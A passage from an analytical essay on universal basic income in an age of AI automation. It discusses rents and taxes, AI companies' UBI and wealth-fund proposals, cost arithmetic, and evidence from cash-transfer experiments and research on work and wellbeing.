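The argument from shared resources becomes stronger if automation increases the rent on things that nobody living made. In the example with 9,900 machines, rent on land rises from 50 to 500. An equal share for each of the 100 people would have been worth half a unit before automation, about the same as their wages, and would be worth five units afterwards, a hundred times their wages by then. Philippe Van Parijs looked for rents in jobs because he thought inheritance taxes would raise so little, but he would not need the rents in jobs in an economy like this one.

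Most capital income is not rent, however. A firm has to build, power and replace its computers, and investors will not pay for them without a return. Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing the unexpected gains of those who benefit when technology devalues labour. They also suggest taxing land, because its supply does not shrink when the government taxes it.

Automation may shrink the total rent from jobs. In the earlier example, 80 jobs, each with a rent of 10, provided 8 for each of 100 people. If only 20 of those jobs remained, with the same rent, each person's share would be 2. The case for paying the surfer would then depend on land and other external assets. That would help its defenders, because White and Barry objected most strongly to counting jobs as assets.

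Automation also makes it harder to accuse the surfer of parasitism. Gijs van Donselaar wanted to give Crazy eight of the island's ten plots because she would farm them and Lazy would not. If a robot farmed all ten, neither would need to farm, and Crazy's willingness to work would no longer be a reason to give her more land. But if she had built the robot, she could still claim a return on it.

### Need, dignity and freedom

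The woman who is too ill to work needs food and care whether the labour share is 60% or 20%. Automation adds nothing to the reasons for supporting her, although it may make support cheaper and put many more people in her position. If there are no jobs, the surfer can no longer earn his food, so the argument from need then applies to him too.

Lower costs matter to people who doubt that the state may tax anyone to help others. Nye argues that light coercion is permissible when the person coerced can prevent enormous harm to others with a trivial sacrifice. In one of his cases, Joe is walking past a drowning child because he does not want wet feet, and a distant bystander threatens to ruin his $200 shoes unless he wades in. Nye thinks that even people with strong views on property rights should find the threat permissible. A 16% tax is not trivial, but richer owners could pay for food and shelter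 with a smaller sacrifice than workers make today.

The argument from dignity also keeps its force, since people's equal worth does not depend on the labour market. One of its examples becomes weaker, because a man who has to tell an official that nobody will hire him reveals little about himself when hardly anyone can find a job.

Officials applying a test would also wrongly refuse more people. Suppose 980 of every 1,000 claimants qualified for support, and officials still got 10% of cases wrong. They would refuse 98 people who qualified and 18 who did not, so about 84% of refusals would be errors. Paying everyone would include the 98, but also the 18. That would be worthwhile even if a wrongful refusal were only a fifth as bad as a wrongful award.

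Automation weakens Karl Widerquist's argument from freedom in one way, because the power to refuse a job means little to someone who never gets an offer. But he also accepts that each person's power to live without working depends on many others choosing to work, and machines could remove that limit. Philip Pettit's worry about dependence becomes more serious, because people who cannot earn anything depend completely on whoever controls their support payments.

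### The people who still have to work

All these changes are much smaller if automation stops partway. Suppose an economy with 100 adults still needs 30 of them to work forty hours a week. Those 30 have a stronger complaint than workers do now, since they support more people and cannot all stop. If anyone could do the work, the 100 adults could share it at twelve hours a week each, and a defender of reciprocity could reasonably insist on that. If the work required a surgeon's training, most people could not share it, however willing they were.

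Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect care to be the main work left after automation. They think robots could feed and wash people but could not give them the attention and affection that good care requires. Women do most of this work now, and more free time may not change that. In one study they cite, stay-at-home fathers did 19 hours of childcare a week while their partners, who earned all the household's income, did 21. If other work disappeared, women could therefore end up doing the caring while men had the leisure.

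The carer who spends her days lifting her disabled father would have a real grievance against the surfer in that society. A UBI would pay them equally, and funding it through automation would not make her work any easier. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider a compulsory care service in which everyone does a fair share. It would apply to the heir as well as the surfer, and it need not threaten anyone's income. They admit that it could also send reluctant and incompetent people to look after the carer's father.

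### Losing the power to bargain

The moral case for support may become strongest just as workers lose the power to demand it. The strikes that won shorter hours succeeded because employers needed the strikers' labor. If a factory can run without workers, its owner loses nothing when they strike.

Some people hope that owners will support a UBI out of self-interest because they need customers. Nieswandt replies that if the owners are the only people with money, they would have to fund the whole UBI that their former workers spend on, say, the owners' shoes, so they might as well give the shoes away. Korinek and Juelfs add that an economy does not need human customers. Firms could sell to other firms that were building more machines, and data centres could replace farms, so no economic law would force the owners to negotiate.

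People would still have votes, but democracy may be less secure when a government does not depend on its citizens' work. Autor and Kausik compare an automated economy with countries that depend on minerals, which often have low labour shares, high inequality and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example is less reassuring for a country that waits to act until its workers are powerless.

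This is a good reason to establish a right to support early, even for someone who doubts that most work will disappear. Korinek and Juelfs propose a small UBI now that rises automatically with the part of national income that does not go to workers. Set at 10% of that part, it would pay out 4 in the economy that produces 100 and 16 in the one that produces 200. If the labour share never fell, the payment would stay modest. A later government could still repeal it, but its supporters would be defending an existing payment instead of asking for a new one when they had nothing left to withhold.

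## Basic income proposals made in response to AI, and how they would be paid for

Korinek and Juelfs want a small UBI now, but the heads of leading AI companies have mostly described basic income as something for later or suggested giving people shares in AI instead of a fixed sum of cash. Their statements range from a staged plan with eligibility rules to remarks without figures.

### Anthropic's three stages

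In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes first trying to slow job losses, for example with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He thinks long-term income support would probably become necessary "for a significant fraction of the labor force" if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour. He suggests a UBI as one form of support, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no tax rates or payment amount, and he leaves open whether the support would go to everyone, as a UBI does, or only to part of the labour force.

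The company's Economic Policy Framework is more specific. In it, Anthropic (2026) ties American policy to the unemployment rate.

At about 5% unemployment, the government would expand existing investment accounts for children to young adults, then to workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving house and other costs of changing jobs. Suppose an account starts with $1,000 and grows by 5% a year after inflation. A newborn would have about $2,400 at eighteen, but someone who lost a job after five years would have less than $1,300. Anthropic accepts that the accounts grow too slowly to cushion near-term layoffs.

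At about 10%, unemployment insurance would last longer. Displaced workers who had used it up would get monthly payments for basic needs, and so would new entrants to the labour market who could document a long job search. People who took jobs in fields short of staff, such as child and elder care, would get more.

The third stage begins when unemployment passes its historical peaks (in the United States, roughly 25% in 1933). Anthropic lists a UBI only at this stage, alongside public funds that own shares in AI companies. It outlines policies for the earlier stages but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this one, so the UBI is an option for further study.

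### From cash to shares and computing power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed an American experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In 2024, according to TechSpot, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, and could use it, resell it or give it away. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough.

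OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's introduction to the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory".

Altman has since suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, Tom's Hardware reports. Talks with the government were very preliminary in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). President Trump has said the public could become a partner in the companies and receive dividends. The Next Web contrasts Altman's version, in which companies would give shares voluntarily, with Bernie Sanders's much more aggressive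 proposal for public ownership.

Shares have a clear advantage over fixed cash because they would pay more as wages fell, if AI took over more of the economy and its owners profited. But AI companies could also replace many workers and then lose their profits to competition, leaving people with neither a wage nor much of a dividend. Computing power would be an even less reliable source of income, because a carer with no use for it would have to sell her allocation every month at the market price.

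Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, goes furthest. Knight quotes him as saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years, that there will be "universal high income", and that people will have no need to save money. The quoted remarks are a prediction rather than a policy, because he doesn't say how much people would receive, where the money would come from or who would run the scheme. Anyone who stops saving because of this prediction will be short of money if it is wrong.

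### What the speakers stand to gain

The economist Lucia Velasco told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI is one of the least neutral parties in this debate. Some of the AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders made these proposals, and Fortune (2026) describes the companies as massively unprofitable. A forecast that AI will do most human work also implies that AI companies will have a great deal to sell. The bioethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon argued in a 2025 article that technology leaders who promote UBI help make their own power look legitimate.

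In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page that accompanies Amodei's essay, Anthropic promises $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. Neither is income support for the public. Anthropic also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of future taxes, but does not say how much that would be.

A company's interest in a proposal doesn't make the proposal bad, and a business that asks for higher taxes on itself deserves some credit. The greater worry is power. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. Citizens who relied on the dividends would have the same interest. And if companies give shares voluntarily, they decide what people receive. Paine wanted his payments to be a right, but donated shares become a right only once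 the law protects them.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion a year, before the government recovers some of the money through taxes.

Suppose the government pays everyone $12,000 a year and charges a flat 30% tax on all income, on top of existing taxes. The break-even income is the yearly payment divided by the tax rate, or $12,000 ÷ 0.3 = $40,000. People with incomes below $40,000 gain, and people with incomes above it lose.

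| Income | New tax | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |
| $80,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |
| Total: $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost, the amount that moves from one person to another, is only $18,000. The person in the middle pays $12,000 and gets the same amount back.

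In this example, the 30% tax exactly covers the payments because the average income is $40,000. Whenever a flat tax raises just enough to fund a UBI, people with the average income break even. The average income of American adults is considerably higher than $40,000, so a 30% tax on all income would raise more than the scheme needs if people earned as much as before. With an average of $80,000, a 15% tax would be enough, and only people with incomes above $80,000 would pay more in tax than they received.

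Net cost leaves out the effect on incentives. The person with $40,000 is no richer or poorer, but now keeps 30 cents less of each extra dollar. If people earned less as a result, the tax would raise less.

Automation could raise the net cost without changing the payment. Suppose four of the five people lose all their income and the fifth gets $200,000 a year from machines. The gross cost and the tax revenue are both still $60,000, but now $48,000 moves from the owner to the other four. The government could collect the tax only from income from capital, because nobody in the group earns a wage.

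### What to tax

OpenAI accepts in its paper that the tax base has to shift. It suggests raising taxes on top-end capital gains, corporate income and lasting AI profits, and perhaps taxing automated labour, according to Fortune (2026).

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give the widest comparison of the options in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They examine how each policy would affect inequality if AI remained a tool, took over some essential tasks, or took over all of them. In the last case, they expect software to become abundant while chips and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income would go to the owners of that physical capital.

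In their analysis, a UBI's effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. They call the payment itself neutral because giving everyone the same sum leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged. This is true of gaps in dollars, but the ratios between incomes shrink. If one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves them $90,000 apart, but the richer person now has about five times as much instead of ten.

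Growiec and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income would have a lasting effect in reducing inequality if the government paid for it with capital taxes and tied the payment to capital income. A fixed payment would fall behind as the economy grew. They expect owners of capital to lobby against tying the payment to capital income.

Owners can avoid capital taxes by moving capital abroad or hiding it. A country that imports most of its AI may also be unable to tax the profits. Land cannot be moved, but taxing it would raise limited revenue. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income. If national income were $50,000 per person, a government that took that entire share would have at most $2,500 a year to give each person. A land tax would raise much more if automation drove up rents as far as some models predict.

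A tax on consumption is harder to avoid by moving investments, and it need not discourage saving. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax falls more heavily on them before the UBI is counted. It would also leave most output untaxed in an economy where machines used that output to build more machines.

A token tax would charge for the use of AI models, whose makers often bill by the token, a small piece of text. Growiec and colleagues expect it to help at first but raise less money over time. For example, if the price of a token fell by 90% while use rose fivefold, a percentage tax on sales would raise half as much as before. Their forecast depends on competition or abundance bringing prices down, and they don't work out what happens under monopoly. If a few companies could keep the price of AI high, a tax on their sales might keep raising money for much longer.

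One proposal is for governments to auction permits to build robots and computing hardware and divide the proceeds equally. Companies would pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to evade.

### Owning the machines

Universal basic capital gives people a share of capital and its returns instead of tax-funded cash. Growiec and colleagues favour both this and a capital-funded UBI. The shares' value rises automatically with the capital stock, and owners have less reason to move money abroad than under heavy taxes. They add that people must not be able to sell their shares, because those who needed rent money would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

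The fund's small size is a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware calculates that a 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. Divided equally, that would give each American adult a one-time payment of about $158. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each adult would get about $6 a year, or about $63 a year if the fund owned half of OpenAI.

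Paying every adult $1,000 a month at the same 4% would require a fund of about $81 trillion, or 95 times OpenAI's value in March. Other companies could contribute, and the shares could rise enormously in value if AI did most of the world's work. But the companies are losing money and might pay no dividends for years, in which case the fund would have to sell shares to make any payments. Such a fund could supplement a basic income but could not fully finance one soon.

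### The AI layoff trap

Some supporters of UBI hope that it would also protect businesses, because workers who lose their wages buy less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* and conclude that a UBI would raise incomes but would not slow layoffs.

One of their numerical examples, scaled to a wage of 100, has seven identical companies in one industry. AI does a worker's task for 30, so replacing the worker saves 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry 35 in sales. The seven companies share that loss equally, so the company that made the layoff loses only 5.

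Fitting AI into a company's work also costs money, from near zero for the easiest task, rising steadily to 100 for the hardest. Each company automates until this cost reaches the saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 5, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the companies decided together, they would subtract the industry's full lost sales of 35 and stop at 35%. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales, *N* is the number of companies and *k* is the cost of automating the hardest task, each company automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that maximises their joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

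By automating to 65%, each company makes only about 1.6 more per original job than if none of them had automated. If all seven had stopped at 35%, each would have made about 6.1 more, and workers would have been better off too. But no company gains by stopping alone, because the others' layoffs would still hurt it.

In this model, a UBI adds the same amount to a company's sales whether or not it automates the next task. The company still gains 70 from replacing a worker and loses 5 in sales, so it still automates 65%. A 30% tax on profits makes no difference either, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax of 30 on each automated task lowers automation to 35%, because the company then gains only 35 from replacing a worker, after the tax and its own lost sales.

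Payments that go only to displaced workers, by contrast, would make layoffs less harmful but not less common. If they raised the share of lost wages that workers recover from 30% to 65%, each layoff would cost the industry only 17.5 in sales. The best joint level of automation would rise to 52.5%, and the companies would automate 67.5%. The gap between the two would halve, but companies would lay off slightly more people than before.

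The model covers only one industry and one period. In its basic version, wages are fixed, AI produces no more than the workers it replaces, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that companies still automate too much, though sometimes by less. They add the UBI to spending without subtracting the taxes that pay for it, and they warn against applying the result to every UBI. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the problem should show up in profits.

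The central assumption of this argument for an automation tax is that businesses need workers as customers. If Korinek and Juelfs are right that companies could sell mostly to one another, lost wages would reduce sales less and the argument would be weaker, though workers would need an income just as much.

An automation tax is also an awkward way to fund a UBI. In the example, it raises 10.5 for each original job, while displaced workers lose 24.5 in wages they do not recover. The more automation the tax prevents, the less it raises. A profit tax that does not discourage automation won't save jobs, but it suits a government that wants to let machines do the work and share the proceeds.

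Collecting a tax on automated tasks would be difficult, because officials would have to know which tasks a company had automated. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital record for every significant AI agent and robot, and a ledger that estimates how much value people and machines each added. Companies would pay a higher rate if they replaced workers and a lower rate if they trained them. Nobody has tested the design, and companies would have good reason to dispute the estimates, since a small change in the share of value credited to machines could change their tax bill.

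### Removing the contribution test or suspending it

| Design | Who qualifies | Ground | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's basic-needs payments | Displaced workers without insurance left, and new entrants who document a job search | Need, when work is hard to find | Suspended for people who can't find work |
| Amodei's long-term support | Much of the labour force, or everyone under a UBI | Permanent loss of work | Depends on the form |
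| OpenAI's wealth fund | Every citizen | A share in AI-driven growth | Removed |
| Altman's basic compute | Everyone | A share in AI itself | Removed |
| Musk's universal high income | Apparently everyone | Abundance | Removed, but with no plan |
| Syed and colleagues' fund | All citizens for the dividend, displaced workers for insurance | Shared wealth and lost wages | Removed for the dividend only |

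Anthropic's payments at 10% unemployment would not reach the surfer, because he is not looking for a job. They would not reach the unpaid carer either, unless she had lost a job or the government counted caring for her father as work in a field short of staff. The illustrator could also miss out, because freelancers in the United States generally don't qualify for regular unemployment insurance, so she has none to use up, and she is not new to the labour market. Separate help for badly hit industries might cover her, and Anthropic's third stage would include people who never qualified for insurance.

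A wealth fund would pay everyone, including people living on an inheritance, but so far only a few dollars a year. The proposals that have some plan behind them and don't require recipients to contribute pay far too little to live on. Payments meant to cover food and housing still go to people who have lost work or can't find it. A capital-funded universal basic income could cover those needs without requiring a contribution, but no company leader has proposed one with a specific amount and tax rate.

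Even a full UBI would only partly settle the matter if a government introduced it because unemployment had passed its historical peak. The surfer's claim would then depend on the shortage of jobs, and Anthropic says that support for temporary shocks should end as the labour market recovers. A dividend from shares the law had given him would be more secure, since a recovery in hiring would not justify taking away his property.

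## What people do with unconditional money, and what paid work gives them besides income

Opponents of unconditional payments often claim that people who get money whatever they do will stop contributing, and that work is good for those who do it, so an income without work would harm the people it was meant to help. Researchers have tested the first claim by giving people money and tracking how they spent their time. They have tested the second mostly by following people who lost a job, left one or never needed one.

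### Four experiments

In each of these experiments, chance decided who got the regular payments and who went into the comparison group.

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany | Finland | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | Every adult in 44 villages |
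| Comparison group | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people who got small fees for answering surveys | Unemployed people on the usual benefit | 100 villages without payments |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month in place of unemployment benefit | About $23 a month |
| Duration | 3 years from 2020 | 3 years from 2021 | 2 years from 2017 | 12 years from 2018 |
| Effect on work | Labour force participation down 3.9 percentage points, hours down 1 to 2 a week | No change in employment, hours down about 1.3 a week (within chance) | Little or none | No change in total hours, but a shift from wage work to self-employment |

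The trial in Texas and Illinois, run by the research organisation OpenResearch and backed by Sam Altman, provides the clearest evidence that people work less when they receive unconditional money. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that, excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $2,000 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For each dollar a household received, its other income was about 29 cents lower. If a government taxed that income at 30%, it would lose about 9 cents in tax for every dollar it paid out.

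Vivalt and colleagues asked the American recipients about working conditions in great detail and found no improvement in the jobs they ended up with. Supporters of basic income often hope that the money will let people wait for better jobs, and recipients did spend longer out of work, adding 1.1 months to an average spell of 7.7 months.

The German pilot appears to contradict all this. *Debunking the social hammock myth*, published by the European basic income campaign UBIE, presents it as proof that people do not become idle when they are given money. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) checked social security records and found almost exactly the same change in employment among recipients as in the control group. A few recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work. That cost the government about €90 a month per person in taxes and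 social insurance contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, although this estimate could also be due to chance.

But the German sample was small. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports 122 recipients, and the published analyses cover 107 of them. With so few people, Bernhard and colleagues can rule out only changes in employment of more than about five percentage points. A fall as large as the American one would fit their data. The estimated cut in hours is also about the same in both countries. The two trials' results are therefore much more alike than the headlines about them, and the American estimate deserves more weight because it comes from nearly ten times as many recipients.

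Finland's basic income experiment replaced the basic unemployment benefit with a payment of roughly the same size, so people who stayed out of work were no richer. But they no longer had to look for a job to get the money, and they could keep all of it if they found one. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, found no clear effect on employment in the first year and about six extra days of work per person in the second. In that second year the government also tightened the rules for people on the ordinary benefit, so the extra days may not be due to the basic income.

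The Finnish result is directly relevant to contribution tests, because officials dropped a job-search requirement and employment did not fall. But they also let people keep the payment when they took a job, which gave them a stronger reason to work and could have hidden some loss of effort from dropping the requirement.

The Kenyan trial is the most ambitious. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports results after about two years of payments. Villagers did less paid farm work for other people and spent slightly more time on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses, many of them shops, rose by 25%, and the total hours that households worked did not fall. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, the charity that makes the payments, but a census of businesses in and around the villages is harder to bias than an opinion survey.

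### Where the time went

People who work less don't necessarily contribute less, since they could spend the time on children, neighbours or study. Recipients in the American trial spent it mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues collected time diaries through a phone app and can rule out even small average changes in time spent on childcare, job search or self-improvement.

Younger recipients may be an exception. CBPP, an American think tank that favours stronger income support, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that recipients in their twenties worked almost two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education. Researchers detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues call the evidence on education only suggestive, and most of their estimates for smaller groups are imprecise.

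In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) asked cash recipients and a control group in Germany how they spent their week. Recipients volunteered for about 80 minutes and the control group for about 57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Time spent on education and chores barely differed. The only clear difference was that recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. According to UBIE, the researchers had expected more volunteering and self-employment but found no clear increase in either.

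The German trial provides little evidence about care, because it recruited only people who lived alone. Its survey also had no category for creative work. Participants in Ireland's pilot spent more time on their art, but they had applied as artists. These trials give no reason to think that a basic income would lead many other people to become artists.

German recipients did contribute more in another way, giving about €155 a month to charity, friends and family, compared with €62 in the control group. This counts as a contribution if the test is whether other people benefit, as a neighbour does when she gets help with her rent. But a defender of reciprocity could answer that passing on a gift is not the same as making something.

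The money did not lead many more people to become carers or volunteers, as some campaigners hope it will, and large numbers of people did not give up work. In the American trial, it raised the share of people outside the labour force by about four percentage points. Some of these people were probably studying, and some may have chosen leisure.

This supports Brian Barry's defence of an unconditional income, which depended on few people choosing to live on it without working. It does much less to answer Stuart White's charge of exploitation, which applies even if only one person does so.

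### Why the results differ

The results in Kenya and the United States differed partly because the money solved different problems. In rural Kenya, where only 13% of households had a bank account, many people could not save or borrow enough to open a shop. A guaranteed payment let them work for themselves. A small investment is less likely to be all a warehouse worker in Dallas needs to start a business, and the American researchers found more interest in starting one but no significant rise in the number of people who did.

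The American and German trials differ most in their findings on wellbeing. In the German trial, Bohmann and colleagues found that recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the control group, and their sense of purpose by 0.25. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.43 is a large gain for a policy of this kind. About nine-tenths of the overall improvement remained 6 and 18 months after the payments ended. In the American trial, researchers could rule out anything more than a trivial lasting gain in mental health.

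Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that Germans who lived alone had the whole sum to themselves, while an American recipient typically shared it with two other people. The Germans were also more likely to be working for pay already (about 94%, compared with 58% of the Americans), and 22% of the American sample were single mothers. Germany has nearly universal health insurance, so a recipient there was less likely to have to spend the money on a medical bill. The trials differ in all these ways at once, so any of these explanations could be right.

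### Temporary money for a few people

None of these trials shows what a country would be like with a permanent UBI. A German recipient who knew that the money would stop in 2024 had good reason to keep her job, because quitting for three years could leave her without one when the payments ended. A lifelong payment might lead more people to quit. It might also lead fewer to quit, since some people may take a break during a trial because they can afford to only then.

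Weak evidence from Kenya suggests that the length of the promise matters. Adults in 80 other villages got the same monthly payment but were promised it for two years instead of twelve. Both groups had received about the same amount by the time of the survey, but businesses had grown less in the villages where the payments were about to end. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

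Lottery winners are another source of evidence because their money is unconditional. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews American and Swedish studies in which 85% to 89% of winners kept working, even in a study where the average prize was worth $7.2 million. Many used the money to work more flexibly, for example by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave or reducing their hours. Those who identified strongly with their work or already had rewarding jobs were more likely to keep working. A cleaner with a bad back might choose differently from a contented engineer, and the overall percentages don't show such differences.

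Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. Bernhard and colleagues cite research that found no change in how many people had jobs, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, too little for most people to stop working.

The number of recipients matters because employers and neighbours react to what other people do. When 107 people in a country of more than 80 million get a basic income, no employer has to raise wages to keep cleaners, and nobody's opinion of idleness changes. If everyone got one, wages for unpleasant work might rise and draw some people back to work, or not working might become more respectable and more people might stop. In Kenya, where whole villages got the money, local wages did go up. That is a good sign for workers, but the result is hard to apply to a rich country.

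The largest gap between these trials and a real UBI is tax. Outside donors or governments funded the payments, so every American, German and Kenyan recipient came out ahead. Under a real UBI, many people would not. In the earlier example of a $12,000 payment funded by a 30% tax, people with incomes of $40,000 broke even and those with more lost money. Losing money might make people work more, but the tax would also reduce what they keep from each extra hour, which might make them work less. The trials included nobody who broke even or lost money, so they measure only how people respond to a net gain.

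### What a job provides besides a wage

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied the Austrian factory settlement of Marienthal in the early 1930s, after its textile mill had closed. Although the unemployed residents had more free time, they borrowed fewer library books and lost track of their days. Jahoda later distinguished earning a living, which is why people take jobs, from five unintended benefits of work. A job structures the day, brings contact with people outside the family, gives a person status and an identity, keeps them active, and ties them to a purpose larger than their own.

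Another psychologist, David Fryer, thought this put too little weight on money. He believed unemployment harms people mainly because they are short of money and cannot plan. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite an Australian study that compared the two theories among unemployed people. Money trouble was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and activity did not.

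The finding about companionship is surprising, but other research partly supports it. Across Europe, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and relatives, but they take less part in clubs and outings, largely because these cost money. An income could fix that directly, but it would not give people a reason to keep a regular schedule.

Losing a job can damage people's health. When Danish plants closed, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it is part of it. Another study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work.

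Unemployed people report being less satisfied with their lives as a whole than people with jobs do. Their day-to-day moods are often no worse, though, because much work is unpleasant and unemployed people have more leisure.

### Choice and stigma

Most retired people are fine without a job. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% hardly changed, 25% dipped and recovered, and 5% steadily improved. But retirement seems to cause some decline in memory and other mental abilities. On average, people also lose a little of their sense of purpose, though those leaving poorly paid or physically hard jobs often gain some.

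The 20% to 30% who feel that they were forced out do much worse, and look more like the unemployed. The gap remains when researchers allow for health and income. Among mothers, too, one study found that having the life they wanted mattered more than having a job. Mothers at home who wanted a job were the worst off, behind even those who went out to work only because they needed the money.

The stigma of unemployment also matters. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed the age at which they could retire early. In Britain, unemployment hurts people less when their partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work.

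Chan and colleagues read these results as evidence that an able-bodied person without a job faces a penalty for breaking a norm, and that the penalty ends at an age when nobody expects them to work. This is very plausible, but some of the relief may also come from escaping the contribution test. A new pensioner stops applying for jobs and answering to the benefits office, and no official can cut the pension for a missed appointment.

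The studies show that choice and stigma both contribute a great deal to the harm of unemployment, though they don't measure each one's share. They also show that being without a job need not make people unhappy. They don't show that work is replaceable for everybody, since retired people have usually worked for decades and can think of their leisure as earned. A thirty-year-old who has never had a job might find it harder to feel that way.

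The six cases fit this pattern quite well. The surfer has chosen his life, and the tides give it some structure. The illustrator did not choose hers, and a monthly payment would cover her rent without restoring her trade. The painter gets purpose from unpaid work. The carer has plenty of structure but little status and perhaps no choice, and studies of older people find that intensive caring often wears down those who do it. Hardly anyone proposes stopping the heir's dividends to give him the routine of a job.

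### Should the state protect work?

The economist Daniel Susskind, in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), argues that the link between work and meaning is far less clear than politicians assume. It varies between people and over history. But policymakers have to take a view on it. If work provides only income, it is enough for the government to replace that income. If work also provides meaning that nothing else can supply, the government has a reason to preserve jobs that machines could do.

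Susskind points out that this is awkward for liberals, who usually want the state to stay neutral between ways of life. A government that spends money to keep people in jobs is backing one idea of how to live. But existing welfare rules already do that when they require a claimant to apply for work instead of painting, so neutrality is at least as much a problem for the contribution test as for anyone who wants to abolish it.

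In *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind favours a basic income with conditions. He thinks a UBI would share out money but would not give people the sense that everyone is contributing. His scheme would require recipients to contribute outside the market in ways the community values, much as a participation income would. Evidence on volunteering gives him some support. Older people who volunteer for even one or two hours a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, which suggests that people can find purpose in much less than a forty-hour week. But most of them chose to volunteer, and the benefits are greater for people who feel appreciated. The same work might do less for people who must do it to receive their income.

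The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is structurally bad for most people, even those who like their jobs. He says employers have great power over their staff, contracts are increasingly insecure, and work spreads into evenings and weekends. A person cannot escape these conditions by finding a nicer boss, because they come from how the labour market operates. He therefore thinks people should welcome the end of work, provided they have an income.

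Danaher does not think free time is enough, because machines may also outdo people in science and other pursuits through which people now achieve things that matter, leaving people as spectators. He proposes a life built around games, by which he means any activities with rules and obstacles that people accept for their own sake. A chess player still develops skill and judgement even though any phone can beat her.

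One objection is that nobody else needs her to win. Shared purpose was one of the benefits that did predict wellbeing among the unemployed Australians, and a game supplies less of it than a hospital shift. The lottery winners also count against Danaher, since most could afford to stop working and did not. He could reply that they live among people who work and admire others who do, so their choice partly reflects the norm he wants to change. The retirees support his view, since games clearly satisfy many people over sixty-five, though I doubt they would satisfy everyone.

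### Paying people off

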